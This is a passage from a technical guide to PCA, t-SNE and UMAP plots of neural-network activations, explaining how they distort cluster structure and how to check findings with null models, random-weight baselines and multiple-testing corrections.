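Each step pulls a pair of points together if $p_{ij} > q_{ij}$ and pushes them apart if $p_{ij} < q_{ij}$. The sum penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing distant points together. A pair of true neighbours placed far apart, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.0001$, adds 0.046 to the sum. If the values are swapped, so that two distant points are placed close together, the pair's own term is slightly negative. This error raises the sum only indirectly, because the $q$ values must total 1, which leaves less for the true neighbours. The layout therefore preserves neighbourhoods much better than larger-scale structure.

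t-SNE preserves near neighbours well in some data. Van der Maaten and Hinton classified images of handwritten digits by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% using distances in the original 784 dimensions and 5.13% using distances on a two-dimensional t-SNE map.

Typical perplexities run from 5 to 50, and most software uses 30. In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (2019), Kobak and Berens generated 15,500 points in 15 groups within three broader classes. PCA showed the three classes but not the groups within them. With perplexity 30, t-SNE showed all 15 groups but placed the isolated ones arbitrarily. Raising the perplexity to 155, or 1% of the sample, drew some related groups together but lost fine detail. Activation studies often have few inputs, so a perplexity of 30 can be too high. If a model has a distinct state for only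 ten of the prompts, t-SNE at that perplexity has to include prompts from outside the group among the neighbours of each of those ten.

### UMAP

The theory behind uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) comes from algebraic topology, but the computation is simpler. UMAP builds a weighted graph of neighbours and then lays the graph out on the page (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018).

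For each point, the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest others. If $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to the nearest of them, the link to neighbour $j$ has weight

$w_{i\to j} = \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$

The algorithm picks $\sigma_i$ so that each point's weights add up to $\log_2 k$. It then combines the weights from the two directions as $w_{ij} = w_{i\to j}+w_{j\to i}-w_{i\to j}w_{j\to i}$, so weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6. A point's link to its nearest neighbour always has weight 1, even if the point is an extreme outlier.

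On the page, the similarity of two points is $v_{ij} = 1/(1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b})$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the minimum-distance setting. The stated aim is to minimise

$-\sum_{i<j}\big[w_{ij}\log v_{ij} + (1-w_{ij})\log(1-v_{ij})\big]$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing the push for every pair would be slow, so each time the software pulls two linked points together, it also pushes one of them away from random points (five by default).

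That shortcut changes the result. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) showed that, with sampling, the push between two points has a weight of about $m\log_2(k)/n$ instead of nearly 1, where $n$ is the number of inputs, $k$ the number of neighbours and $m$ the number of random points. With 10,000 inputs, 15 neighbours and five random points, the weight is about 0.002, or 500 times weaker than the published formula implies. As a result, UMAP ignores most of the detail in its link weights and mainly reproduces which points are linked. It can also squeeze shapes. A flat ring of 1,000 points shrank almost to a thin line, although the data were already two-dimensional. Following the published formula more closely does not fix this, because *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) found that it produces too much repulsion in practice.

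Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, showed that t-SNE and UMAP are closely related. They multiplied the attraction in t-SNE by about four and got pictures like UMAP's. On handwritten digits, ordinary t-SNE gave ten clusters with little white space between them. The extra attraction shrank the clusters and opened wide gaps, although the data had not changed, so a researcher can't use the width of a gap in a UMAP plot to measure how distinct two groups are.

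UMAP's two main settings are the neighbour count $k$, usually 15, and the minimum distance, usually 0.1. A small $k$ shows fine detail but tends to break the data into many pieces, some of which may be sampling noise. A large $k$ shows broader structure but blurs the detail. The minimum distance controls how close together points can be in the picture, and McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

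### Starting positions and random seeds

Both t-SNE and UMAP start from an initial layout and improve it in small steps. They can stop at a layout that no small step improves, even if a better one exists. The final picture therefore depends on the starting layout and on the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices.

In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) sampled 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with tears in it. Both reproduced the circle when they started from an informative layout, which was the PCA plot for t-SNE and Laplacian eigenmaps (computed directly from the neighbour graph) for UMAP.

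In an earlier comparison, UMAP had appeared to preserve large-scale structure better than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman repeated the comparison on three biological datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells and varied the starting layout separately from the method. They measured how well distances in the plot correlated with distances in the original space, and how well plots of random subsamples agreed with the plot of the full data.

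| Method and start | Correlation of distances | Agreement of subsamples |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |

UMAP's advantage over t-SNE came from its starting layout. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* reports that most t-SNE programs now start from a PCA layout. An older t-SNE plot may well have started from a random one, and if so, the positions of its clusters relative to one another mean almost nothing.

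An informative start makes plots repeatable, but a repeatable plot can still be wrong. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports running UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, with default settings. In a dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. A featureless three-dimensional cloud gave nearly the same picture every time, with dense and sparse patches that the cloud did not have. Rerunning with new seeds would not have exposed these false patches, so the researchers also added a little noise to the data, or dropped some of the points, before each run. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false detail with little loss of measured quality in the plots.

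### Reading the plot

The same visual feature can carry information in a PCA plot and almost none in the other two.

| Feature | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Directions in the full space, each with a share of variance | No meaning, since rotating the plot changes nothing |
| Distance between groups | True separation along two directions | Unreliable, especially for isolated groups |
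| Size and density of a group | True spread along two directions | Mostly a product of local rescaling and settings |
| Empty space | A real gap along those directions | Depends heavily on the balance of attraction and repulsion |
| Two points close together | May be far apart in other directions | Often neighbours, though not always |

PCA drops directions from the data, which can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. If a clean gap separates two groups in a PCA plot, a gap at least as wide exists in the full space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be separate in the full space. t-SNE and UMAP can exaggerate separations as well as hide them, and Bergam and colleagues proved that the strength of the original clusters can't always be inferred from a t-SNE plot.

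Hoyt and Owen add that in t-SNE, the position of a cluster far from all the others may depend strongly on the random seed, but if two clusters touch or overlap, their placement next to each other is likely to be more stable.

### Choosing a method and reporting it

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. They measured what share of each point's ten nearest neighbours stayed among its ten nearest in the plot, and how well distances in the plot correlated with the original distances. t-SNE was best at keeping neighbours, while PCA and a method that fits all pairwise distances were best at keeping the overall layout. These results suggest, roughly, that PCA suits questions about broad arrangement, such as how far apart two sets of prompts lie or whether activations shift steadily as requests become more harmful. t-SNE seems better suited to finding small groups that nobody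 has labelled, and UMAP to finding larger ones. t-SNE and UMAP are not good first choices for studying gradual change, because in data from developing brain tissue both broke up a continuous progression that other methods showed.

PCA is also the natural choice for placing new prompts on an existing map, because the directions stay fixed and the formula applies to any vector. Ordinary t-SNE has no such formula. Kobak and Berens put a new point at the median map position of its ten nearest neighbours in the old data, which works if the old data contain something similar. A prompt unlike all the old ones still has ten nearest neighbours, so it also gets a position, which won't show that the prompt is out of distribution.

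None of the three plots is enough to decide how many groups there are. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running a clustering algorithm on a two-dimensional layout, since it will pick up the layout's distortions. Colouring a plot by clusters found in that same plot is also circular, because the colours will match the visible groups whether or not those groups exist in the original data.

Trying several methods and settings is good practice. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in choosing the best of several maps, since the purpose was to look at the data, and that is reasonable during exploration. But when a map is used as evidence for a claim, readers need to know how many others the researcher saw and whether they looked similar. They also need to know how the data was preprocessed. Researchers often reduce it to 30 or 50 principal components before running t-SNE, which can change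 the result if it discards much of the variance. The distance measure matters too. In an example from openTSNE's software guide *Preserving global structure*, starting from a PCA layout brought related points closer together, and also using cosine distance improved the layout further.

Both axes of a plot should have the same scale, since stretching one distorts the distances between points. A PCA plot should give each axis's share of the variance. A t-SNE or UMAP plot is better without tick marks, which can lead readers to measure distances. Drawing the points in random order keeps the last colour drawn from covering the others.

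For the invented case of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, an adequate caption for a UMAP plot might read as follows, with made-up figures:

> This plot shows a UMAP projection of layer-20 activation vectors at the last prompt token, for 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. We centred the vectors and kept 50 principal components (71% of variance). We then ran umap-learn 0.5.0 with cosine distance, 15 neighbours, a minimum distance of 0.1, Laplacian-eigenmaps initialisation and seed 1. Twenty other seeds and neighbour counts from 5 to 50 gave similar plots. The plot keeps 31% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, and its distances correlate at 0.42 with those in the full space. Colours show the labels of the source collections, which have a silhouette score of 0.04 in the full space.

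## Structure that projections invent or hide

A t-SNE or UMAP plot can show two clearly separated clusters even when the silhouette score in the full space is close to zero, like the 0.04 in the caption above. This can happen because the plot exaggerates a trivial difference or because the score fails to reflect a real one. The mathematics of t-SNE explains why we can't tell which from the plot alone.

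### How different data give the same plot

t-SNE turns squared distances into neighbour probabilities, and the layout depends on the data only through those probabilities. Suppose someone adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance $d_{ij}^2$. The probability that point $i$ picks point $j$ becomes

$\dfrac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \dfrac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$

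The extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The algorithm also finds the same widths $\sigma_i$, because it sets them from these probabilities. The old and new data therefore have the same set of t-SNE solutions.

Two pairs of points are enough to show the effect. In this example, the squared distance is 1 between points in the same pair and 9 between points in different pairs.

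| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances, within and between | 1 and 9 | 101 and 109 |
| Distances, within and between | 1 and 3 | 10.05 and 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Probability of picking the partner, with $2\sigma^2 = 4$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

An easy way to construct data like those in the last column is to give each point one extra coordinate of its own, equal to $\sqrt{50}$ for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{50}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds 100 to their squared distance.

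Bergam and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points each, and any fraction $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is $\varepsilon$ times the original and whose t-SNE solutions are the same at every perplexity. A plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can therefore come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0. They also built such an "impostor" for real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original's, although its clusters were far less separated in the full space. The solutions no longer match exactly if the data are first reduced with PCA, as many researchers do, but Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from data with very different silhouettes.

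The theorem shows that the plot contains no information about how large the gap between groups is compared with the distances inside them. It doesn't show that t-SNE makes groups out of nothing, because the impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every cell still has the same nearest neighbour.

t-SNE's tendency to ignore a constant added to every squared distance can be useful, because noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each one. In the earlier example of two groups that hardly overlap but have a silhouette score of only 0.02, noise adds about 8,192. t-SNE largely ignores this, so its islands would be a better guide than the silhouette score. Bergam and colleagues saw this effect in plots of two bell-shaped groups. As they raised the number of dimensions from 250 to 4,000, the distances became nearly uniform but the plots changed little.

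### Small changes with large effects

The same property also makes t-SNE unstable. Shrinking a dataset and then adding a large enough constant to its squared distances makes them almost equal without changing its t-SNE solutions. Every picture t-SNE can produce is therefore a solution for some dataset whose squared distances are all within 1% of each other, or within any smaller margin. This means that two datasets with nearly identical distances can give any two of these pictures. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by at most 1%, and got strikingly different plots.

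They chose those changes deliberately, and random noise would rarely produce a particular shape. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so the small differences that determine the plot may be noise.

A single added point can also destroy a plot's clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while PCA still showed both. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the squared distance between two points in a group is about 4,000, but the squared distance from either one to the overall average is only a little over 2,000. So the added point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE assigns it probability that would otherwise have gone to members of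 the same group. The damage is worse at low perplexity. One added point still had this effect among 5,000, although it disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE.

Bergam and colleagues made a t-SNE plot of vectors that the language model RoBERTa produced for 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 220 points, each partway between a cluster centre and an average of ten random articles, halved the plot's silhouette score. Researchers could do something similar by accident if they add a group's average activation vector to the data to mark the group's centre. It is safer to compute the layout without the average and mark the centre afterwards.

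By contrast, adding 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles left the plotted clusters intact, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the other points. Each point's probabilities of picking neighbours add up to 1 however far away the neighbours are, so t-SNE has to place even an extreme outlier fairly close to something. Bergam and colleagues measured how far a point stands out by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the width of those other points. In a large dataset, no t-SNE solution can have a value much above 3.3, however high the value is in the original data, and in practice they seldom saw more than 0.2.

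This makes t-SNE a poor way to look for rare, unusual states. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent records separate. UMAP tends to place outliers even deeper inside clusters than t-SNE does. If a few prompts put a model into an unusual state, the distances from their representations to their nearest neighbours in the full space are more likely to reveal it than a t-SNE or UMAP plot.

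### What the guarantees cover

Other proofs show that t-SNE finds clusters when they are distinct enough. They concern early exaggeration, the first few hundred steps, when the algorithm multiplies the attraction between neighbours by a factor such as 12. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that this phase recovers well-separated clusters. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proved that t-SNE shows every cluster if the clusters are round, well separated and not too unequal in size.

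Their theorem also requires the number of clusters to be much smaller than the fifth root of the number of points. For 1,000 prompts the fifth root is about 4, so, read literally, the guarantee barely covers two clusters. t-SNE often works when the theorem's conditions aren't met, but Bergam and colleagues cite real datasets outside those conditions whose clear clusters it failed to show even after tuning.

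Under these guarantees, if the data contain well-separated clusters, the plot will show them. Readers of a plot need the reverse, that well-separated clusters in the plot are also present in the data, but Bergam and colleagues' results show that this does not hold in general. Some settings can also make clusters look more distinct without any change in the data. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) describes late exaggeration, which strengthens the attraction between points again in the final steps. On a million images of digits, this made the clusters contract and look more distinct. Bergam and colleagues also report a proof that any method that draws data in a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods in almost all datasets, so a better algorithm would not remove the problem.

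De Bodt and colleagues nevertheless defend these plots as tools for exploration. They mainly argue that a plot can show researchers something they had no reason to test for. Plots have led members of the group to clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and have exposed wrong labels and duplicated samples. De Bodt and colleagues add that clustering arguably distorts data more, because it forces every point into a category, yet it has attracted less criticism. They also think that publishing a plot lets readers examine data that few of them would download. But they say that no such plot should support a definitive statement about the data, and that researchers must test whatever it suggests by other means. In a safety argument, a plot can therefore justify running a test, but the evidence has to come from the test.

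### Misleading plots in genetics, brain imaging and physics

Exaggerated gaps in a UMAP plot can mislead readers, as a disputed plot of human genomes shows. A project to sequence the genomes of a million US volunteers plotted them with UMAP and coloured the points by self-reported race. The points appeared to form clearly defined clusters. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, critics objected that the figure falsely implied that biology determines race and that it oversimplified genetic ancestry. The paper also calls the well-defined clusters an artefact of UMAP.

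When de Bodt and colleagues plotted 3,450 genomes from 26 populations, the clusters in t-SNE and UMAP matched recent shared ancestry, so the methods had not invented them. The gaps between clusters were misleading, because a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. PCA showed a more continuous pattern, with many Central and South Americans lying between the groups from which they have recent ancestry. But its first two components held only 5.8% of the variance, and some people who overlapped with others in that plot were separate along the third component. The choice of people may also have contributed to the gaps, because sampling 26 separate populations can leave out those who would fill them. Sampling only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts could likewise contribute to gaps in a plot of activations.

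In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress and reconstruct 818 brain scans. They projected its activations with several methods, then tested which of 116 brain regions were related to the projected coordinates in a way that distinguished the diagnoses. When they compared healthy people with people who had mild cognitive impairment, they found no such regions using PCA. They found at most 3 using UMAP and between 1 and 11 using t-SNE, depending on the layer and the coordinate. With partial least squares, they found that all 116 regions met the test.

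Partial least squares uses the diagnoses to choose its directions, and Gorriz and colleagues attribute its perfect result to overfitting. They interpret the extra regions found with t-SNE as a sign of its sensitivity, but their lists give reason to doubt this. Across nine combinations of layer and coordinate, two regions appeared three times and none appeared more often, which is about what random selection would give.

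They also warn that statistical significance can mislead. With 300 scans, a correlation just above 0.11 is significant but explains only about 1.2% of the variance. Testing 116 regions at the usual 5% threshold would give about six false positives if no region mattered. After correcting for such effects, they concluded that patterns "may look meaningful on t-SNE plots" but still fail the tests.

PCA can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates, although it can't create a gap that isn't in the data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a study in which Shinn found these "phantom oscillations" when signals were smooth in time or space, or were shifted copies of one another. In smooth data, values at neighbouring moments vary together. A slow wave captures most of that shared variation, so it becomes the first component, and faster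 waves become the later ones.

A projection can show a convincing pattern even when the data are random. If a point takes random steps through thousands of dimensions, the first principal component of its path is half a wave and holds about 61% of the variance. The second is a full wave and holds about 15%. Plotted against each other, the two components form an arch, although the path has no real turning point. The same arch could appear when researchers track a model's activations through a long text or over the course of training.

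*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei. In a PCA plot, the vectors the network had learned for successive numbers of protons or neutrons formed a helix, and the researchers had to rule out that PCA itself had produced this pattern. They kept only the first few components, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network, which still made most of its predictions well. This shows that the network relies on those directions, but it is weak evidence about the helix itself, because a wave produced by PCA would also lie in the top components.

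Two other findings are stronger evidence. The plot separated even from odd proton numbers, which smoothness can't explain, because smoothness would keep consecutive numbers close together. When Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the points and stretched it, the predictions shifted by a constant amount, so the shape affected the output.

PCA can also miss structure because it uses only averages and covariances. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a plain cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and a drawing of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

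### Checking a plot

The most useful check is to measure the apparent structure in the full space. Bergam and colleagues distinguished their impostor from the real data by drawing the distances between all pairs of points as a heat map, in which the impostor's clusters were visibly fainter. A silhouette score would have shown the difference too, but noise in many dimensions can also lower the score.

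It therefore helps to add a measure that a constant can't affect, such as the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that have the same label. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, labels unrelated to the representations would give a share of about 50%. A share near 100% with a silhouette of 0.04 suggests that the groups are distinct but that the gap between them is small compared with their spread. If both figures are low, the islands in the plot probably don't correspond to the labels. For loops, de Bodt and colleagues recommend persistent homology, which detects holes in the original data.

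A second check is to rerun the projection with other seeds and settings. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a version of t-SNE for networks of linked items. Layouts that started from random positions differed between seeds by about 17% to 27% of their size, even after being rotated to match as closely as possible. If a researcher changes the perplexity and the starting positions together, either change could have caused a cluster to split. *LambdaLens* therefore keeps the starting positions fixed while varying one setting, then repeats the comparison with other seeds.

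Comparing dozens of plots by eye is difficult, so *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* combines them. The method rotates and scales the plots to align them, then gives each point its median position. An ellipse around each point can show how far that point moves between runs. On most measures of quality, the median plot did about as well as a single UMAP run.

Combining plots removes only errors that vary between runs, so the false patches that UMAP draws in a featureless cloud remain. Adding noise or dropping points before each run helps with these patches, but larger disturbances made the overall layout clearer and the fine detail less clear. With 25% noise, points were most often closest to the centre of their own class, but the plots preserved close neighbours less well. None of these methods would correct t-SNE's insensitivity to an added constant, which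 affects every run equally.

Other tools look for individual points that a plot misplaces. *LambdaLens* mentions GhostUMAP, which measures how much each point moves between UMAP runs, and scDEED, which flags dubious neighbourhoods in plots of cells. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a projection stretches or shrinks the area around each point in each direction. It does this by fitting a linear map from the full space to the page, using the positions of nearby points. The method works with any projection because it needs only the original points and their positions on the page. But it assumes that the projection changes smoothly near each point, so it is likely to be least accurate where t-SNE or UMAP has separated neighbours.

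A simpler test is to count how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space remain near it in the projection, and to colour the points by that count. If most points along the edge of an isolated group have lost their original neighbours, the projection may have created the gap beside it.

### Clustering before or after projecting

Clustering a two-dimensional layout carries the layout's distortions into the cluster labels, so it is safer to cluster first and then use the plot to display the result. In the full space, however, distances are often nearly equal, which makes it hard for density-based methods to distinguish crowded regions from sparse ones. Researchers therefore commonly reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, and usually have to choose how far to reduce it and by which method.

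Spectral clustering, a well-established method, projects the points using Laplacian eigenmaps and then runs k-means on the result. Linderman and Steinerberger connect t-SNE's early phase to this method, and Bergam and colleagues cite a later proof that the two become equivalent as the dataset grows. The connection helps explain why t-SNE finds clusters so well. It is a weaker argument for clustering the finished plot, because t-SNE runs many more steps after the early phase.

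A popular compromise in some fields is to reduce the data to between five and ten dimensions with UMAP and then run a density-based clustering method. De Bodt and colleagues call the results promising but say the approach still needs benchmarks and theory. The extra dimensions give the points more room, which should reduce tearing. But UMAP still pulls neighbours strongly together, which compresses groups and can exaggerate the separation between them. This can affect the clustering algorithm's output as well as how a plot looks.

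A reasonable default for activation vectors is to correct any dominant coordinates, keep enough principal components to hold most of the variance, cluster in that space and colour the plot by cluster. As with a PCA plot, a gap between clusters in the reduced space also exists in the corrected full space. A researcher who instead clusters a UMAP layout of five or ten dimensions can compare those clusters with the PCA clusters, using the adjusted Rand index, to see how far the result depends on UMAP.

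Clustering before projecting also shows where the two methods disagree. If one cluster covers two islands in the projection, either the projection has split one group or the clustering has merged two. The distances between the islands' members in the full space can help determine which happened.

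## Checking that the structure was learned

Clusters that exist in the full space may have nothing to do with learning. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, ran k-means on the pixels of handwritten 0s, 1s, 3s and 8s, after removing the correlations between pixels. The four clusters roughly matched the four digits, and 94% of the images in one cluster were 1s. A researcher who found the same clusters in a network's activations could easily conclude that training had produced them, even though the grouping was already in the images.

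The architecture can also produce patterns, even without training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) plotted every coordinate of a model's activation vectors across its layers, with twenty prompts overlaid, and found a banded lattice of diamonds. The same lattice appeared in models with random weights, and training only skewed it.

### Null models

A null model is a comparison case known to lack the claimed property. Researchers analyze it in the same way as the real network and check whether the results differ. They use different kinds of null model to answer different questions.

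| Null model | What it removes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, random weights | All learning | Would the inputs and architecture give this structure anyway? |
| Partly trained checkpoints (saved copies) | Later training | When did the structure appear? |
| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and labels | Could the method find this match by chance or overfitting? |
| Word counts or raw pixels | The network | Is the structure already easy to read from the inputs? |

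Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) made several of these comparisons in *From Encoding to Generation*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activation vectors as input, to tell which of ten emotions a short text described. The best probe scored 63.6% on new texts. Guessing would score 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, so overfitting could not explain the result. But a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 54.6%, so about 45 of the probe's 54 points above chance could be reached without the network. Word frequencies worked slightly better than the activations for telling "afraid" from "terrified".

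*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison a requirement. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it outperforms both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. This is hard to achieve for some safety topics because the text classifier leaves little room for improvement. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that a classifier using only word frequencies scored between 0.90 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing, at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

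Testing on inputs with misleading wording can make a probe's advantage over a text classifier easier to see. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a query calls for. On ordinary queries, the probe for one Llama model beat the best text classifier by 8 percentage points. On 220 queries with misleading wording, both did worse, but the probe's lead grew to 22 points.

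Checkpoints help locate the source of a separation. If the separation is already large very early in training, as Maruyama and Pace found with rephrased prompts, the inputs are the likely cause. Comparisons with networks trained for a different purpose help show whether a structure is specific to one task. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compared each network with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. It counted a result only if the result exceeded the 95th percentile of those comparison networks. Shuffling was useless there because it destroyed the smoothness of the data, so every smooth quantity passed.

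### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Of the 8,064 small volumes they tested, 16 showed a significant response, some of them inside the salmon's brain cavity. None remained significant after the team corrected for the number of tests.

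*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights so that it retained nothing from training. The study passed 300 film reviews through the model and averaged each review's activation vectors over its tokens. It computed principal components at each layer and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some components passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A probe trained on the averaged vectors also predicted sentiment better than chance on reviews it had not seen.

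Running many tests would likely produce these correlations by chance. With 12 layers and 50 components per layer, for example, there are 600 tests, and about 30 will pass at the 5% level even if no component is related to sentiment. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. With 300 reviews, this raises the correlation needed to pass from about 0.11 to about 0.23.

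The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$. This limits the expected share of accepted findings that are false to 5%, at least when the tests are independent. It would accept exactly 30 of the 600 components only if the 30th p-value were 0.0025 or lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicts that its weak correlations would fail both corrections.

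A probe's success can survive any such correction because the association it finds may be real. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and random layers scramble the numbers representing those words without erasing the differences between them. Collecting more reviews would make the result more significant, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to recognise sentiment. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this mistake, because it also breaks the link between the words and the sentiment.

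### Comparing a trained network with random ones

The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. Researchers give the same architecture $B$ different sets of random weights, repeat the whole analysis on each, and record the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. If the trained network scores $T_{\text{obs}}$, the p-value is

$p = \dfrac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$

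where $\#$ counts the random networks that score at least as well. Suppose a probe reaches 74% on the trained network, and two of 19 random networks reach 74% or more. Then $p = 3/20 = 0.15$, which is weak evidence of learning. If no random network reaches 74%, $p = 1/20 = 0.05$, the lowest value possible with 19 of them. With 100 random networks the lowest is 0.0099.

A researcher who reports the trained network's best layer should repeat that selection for each random network and compute $T_b$ from its best layer. This guards against the inflation that Noël measured. Testing 12 layers separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 239 random networks, because the significance threshold for each layer falls to 0.05/12.

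*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to trained models, with 100 random versions of each. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and it kept the learned vectors for each token while randomising only the layers above them. Those token vectors already explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. The final trained layers clearly beat the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography there, but much less than a comparison with guessing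 would suggest.

Some structure is much clearer in a trained model than in an untrained one. *Perturbation* (2026) measured how well a language model separates nouns made from verbs, such as "teacher", from comparatives such as "taller". On a scale where about 0.5 is chance, the trained model scored 0.89 and the same model with random weights scored 0.52.

### Limits of the random baseline

One can object that random networks are the wrong standard, because they also carry useful structure. A trained network may well use a grouping it inherited from its inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this for parts of speech, noting that the layers that failed the test still contain much of that information. Failing the test therefore undermines the claim that training produced the groups, but not the claim that the output depends on them.

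Subtracting a random network's score from a trained network's also does not always measure learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) scored how similarly 14 language models arrange the same 800 problems. Untrained models averaged 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so the subtraction would give a negative amount of learned similarity, which makes little sense. Because untrained models can score this high, a high similarity score alone is poor evidence of shared learning.

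Some measures barely respond to training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break each activation vector down into a few learned directions. Automatic ratings of how easily those directions can be explained were often similar for trained and random models. *SAEBench* (2025) found only slightly higher ratings for a trained model, although ordinary probes were typically much more accurate on trained models than on random ones. If a trained model and a random one score the same, the measure may be at fault, so it makes sense to try another before concluding that nothing was learned.

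Different null models can also lead to different conclusions. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label that a probe could learn only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on these labels. Probes on one layer of a language model identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random baseline, but were much more selective. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on arbitrary labels fell substantially when the network had random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

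Beating random networks doesn't settle what a network has learned, so matched controls are still necessary.

### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Researchers often cluster a network's activations and then test whether the clusters differ significantly. They nearly always do, because the clustering algorithm groups similar points together and separates different ones. For example, splitting 100 numbers from a single normal distribution at their average gives two halves whose means differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. An ordinary t-test on the halves will give a p-value below $10^{-20}$, although there is only one group. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes using the same data to form and test clusters as "double dipping".

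In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed the effect on real data. They used an algorithm to divide 600 blood cells of a single type into three clusters. The ordinary test gave a p-value below $10^{-307}$ for every pair of clusters.

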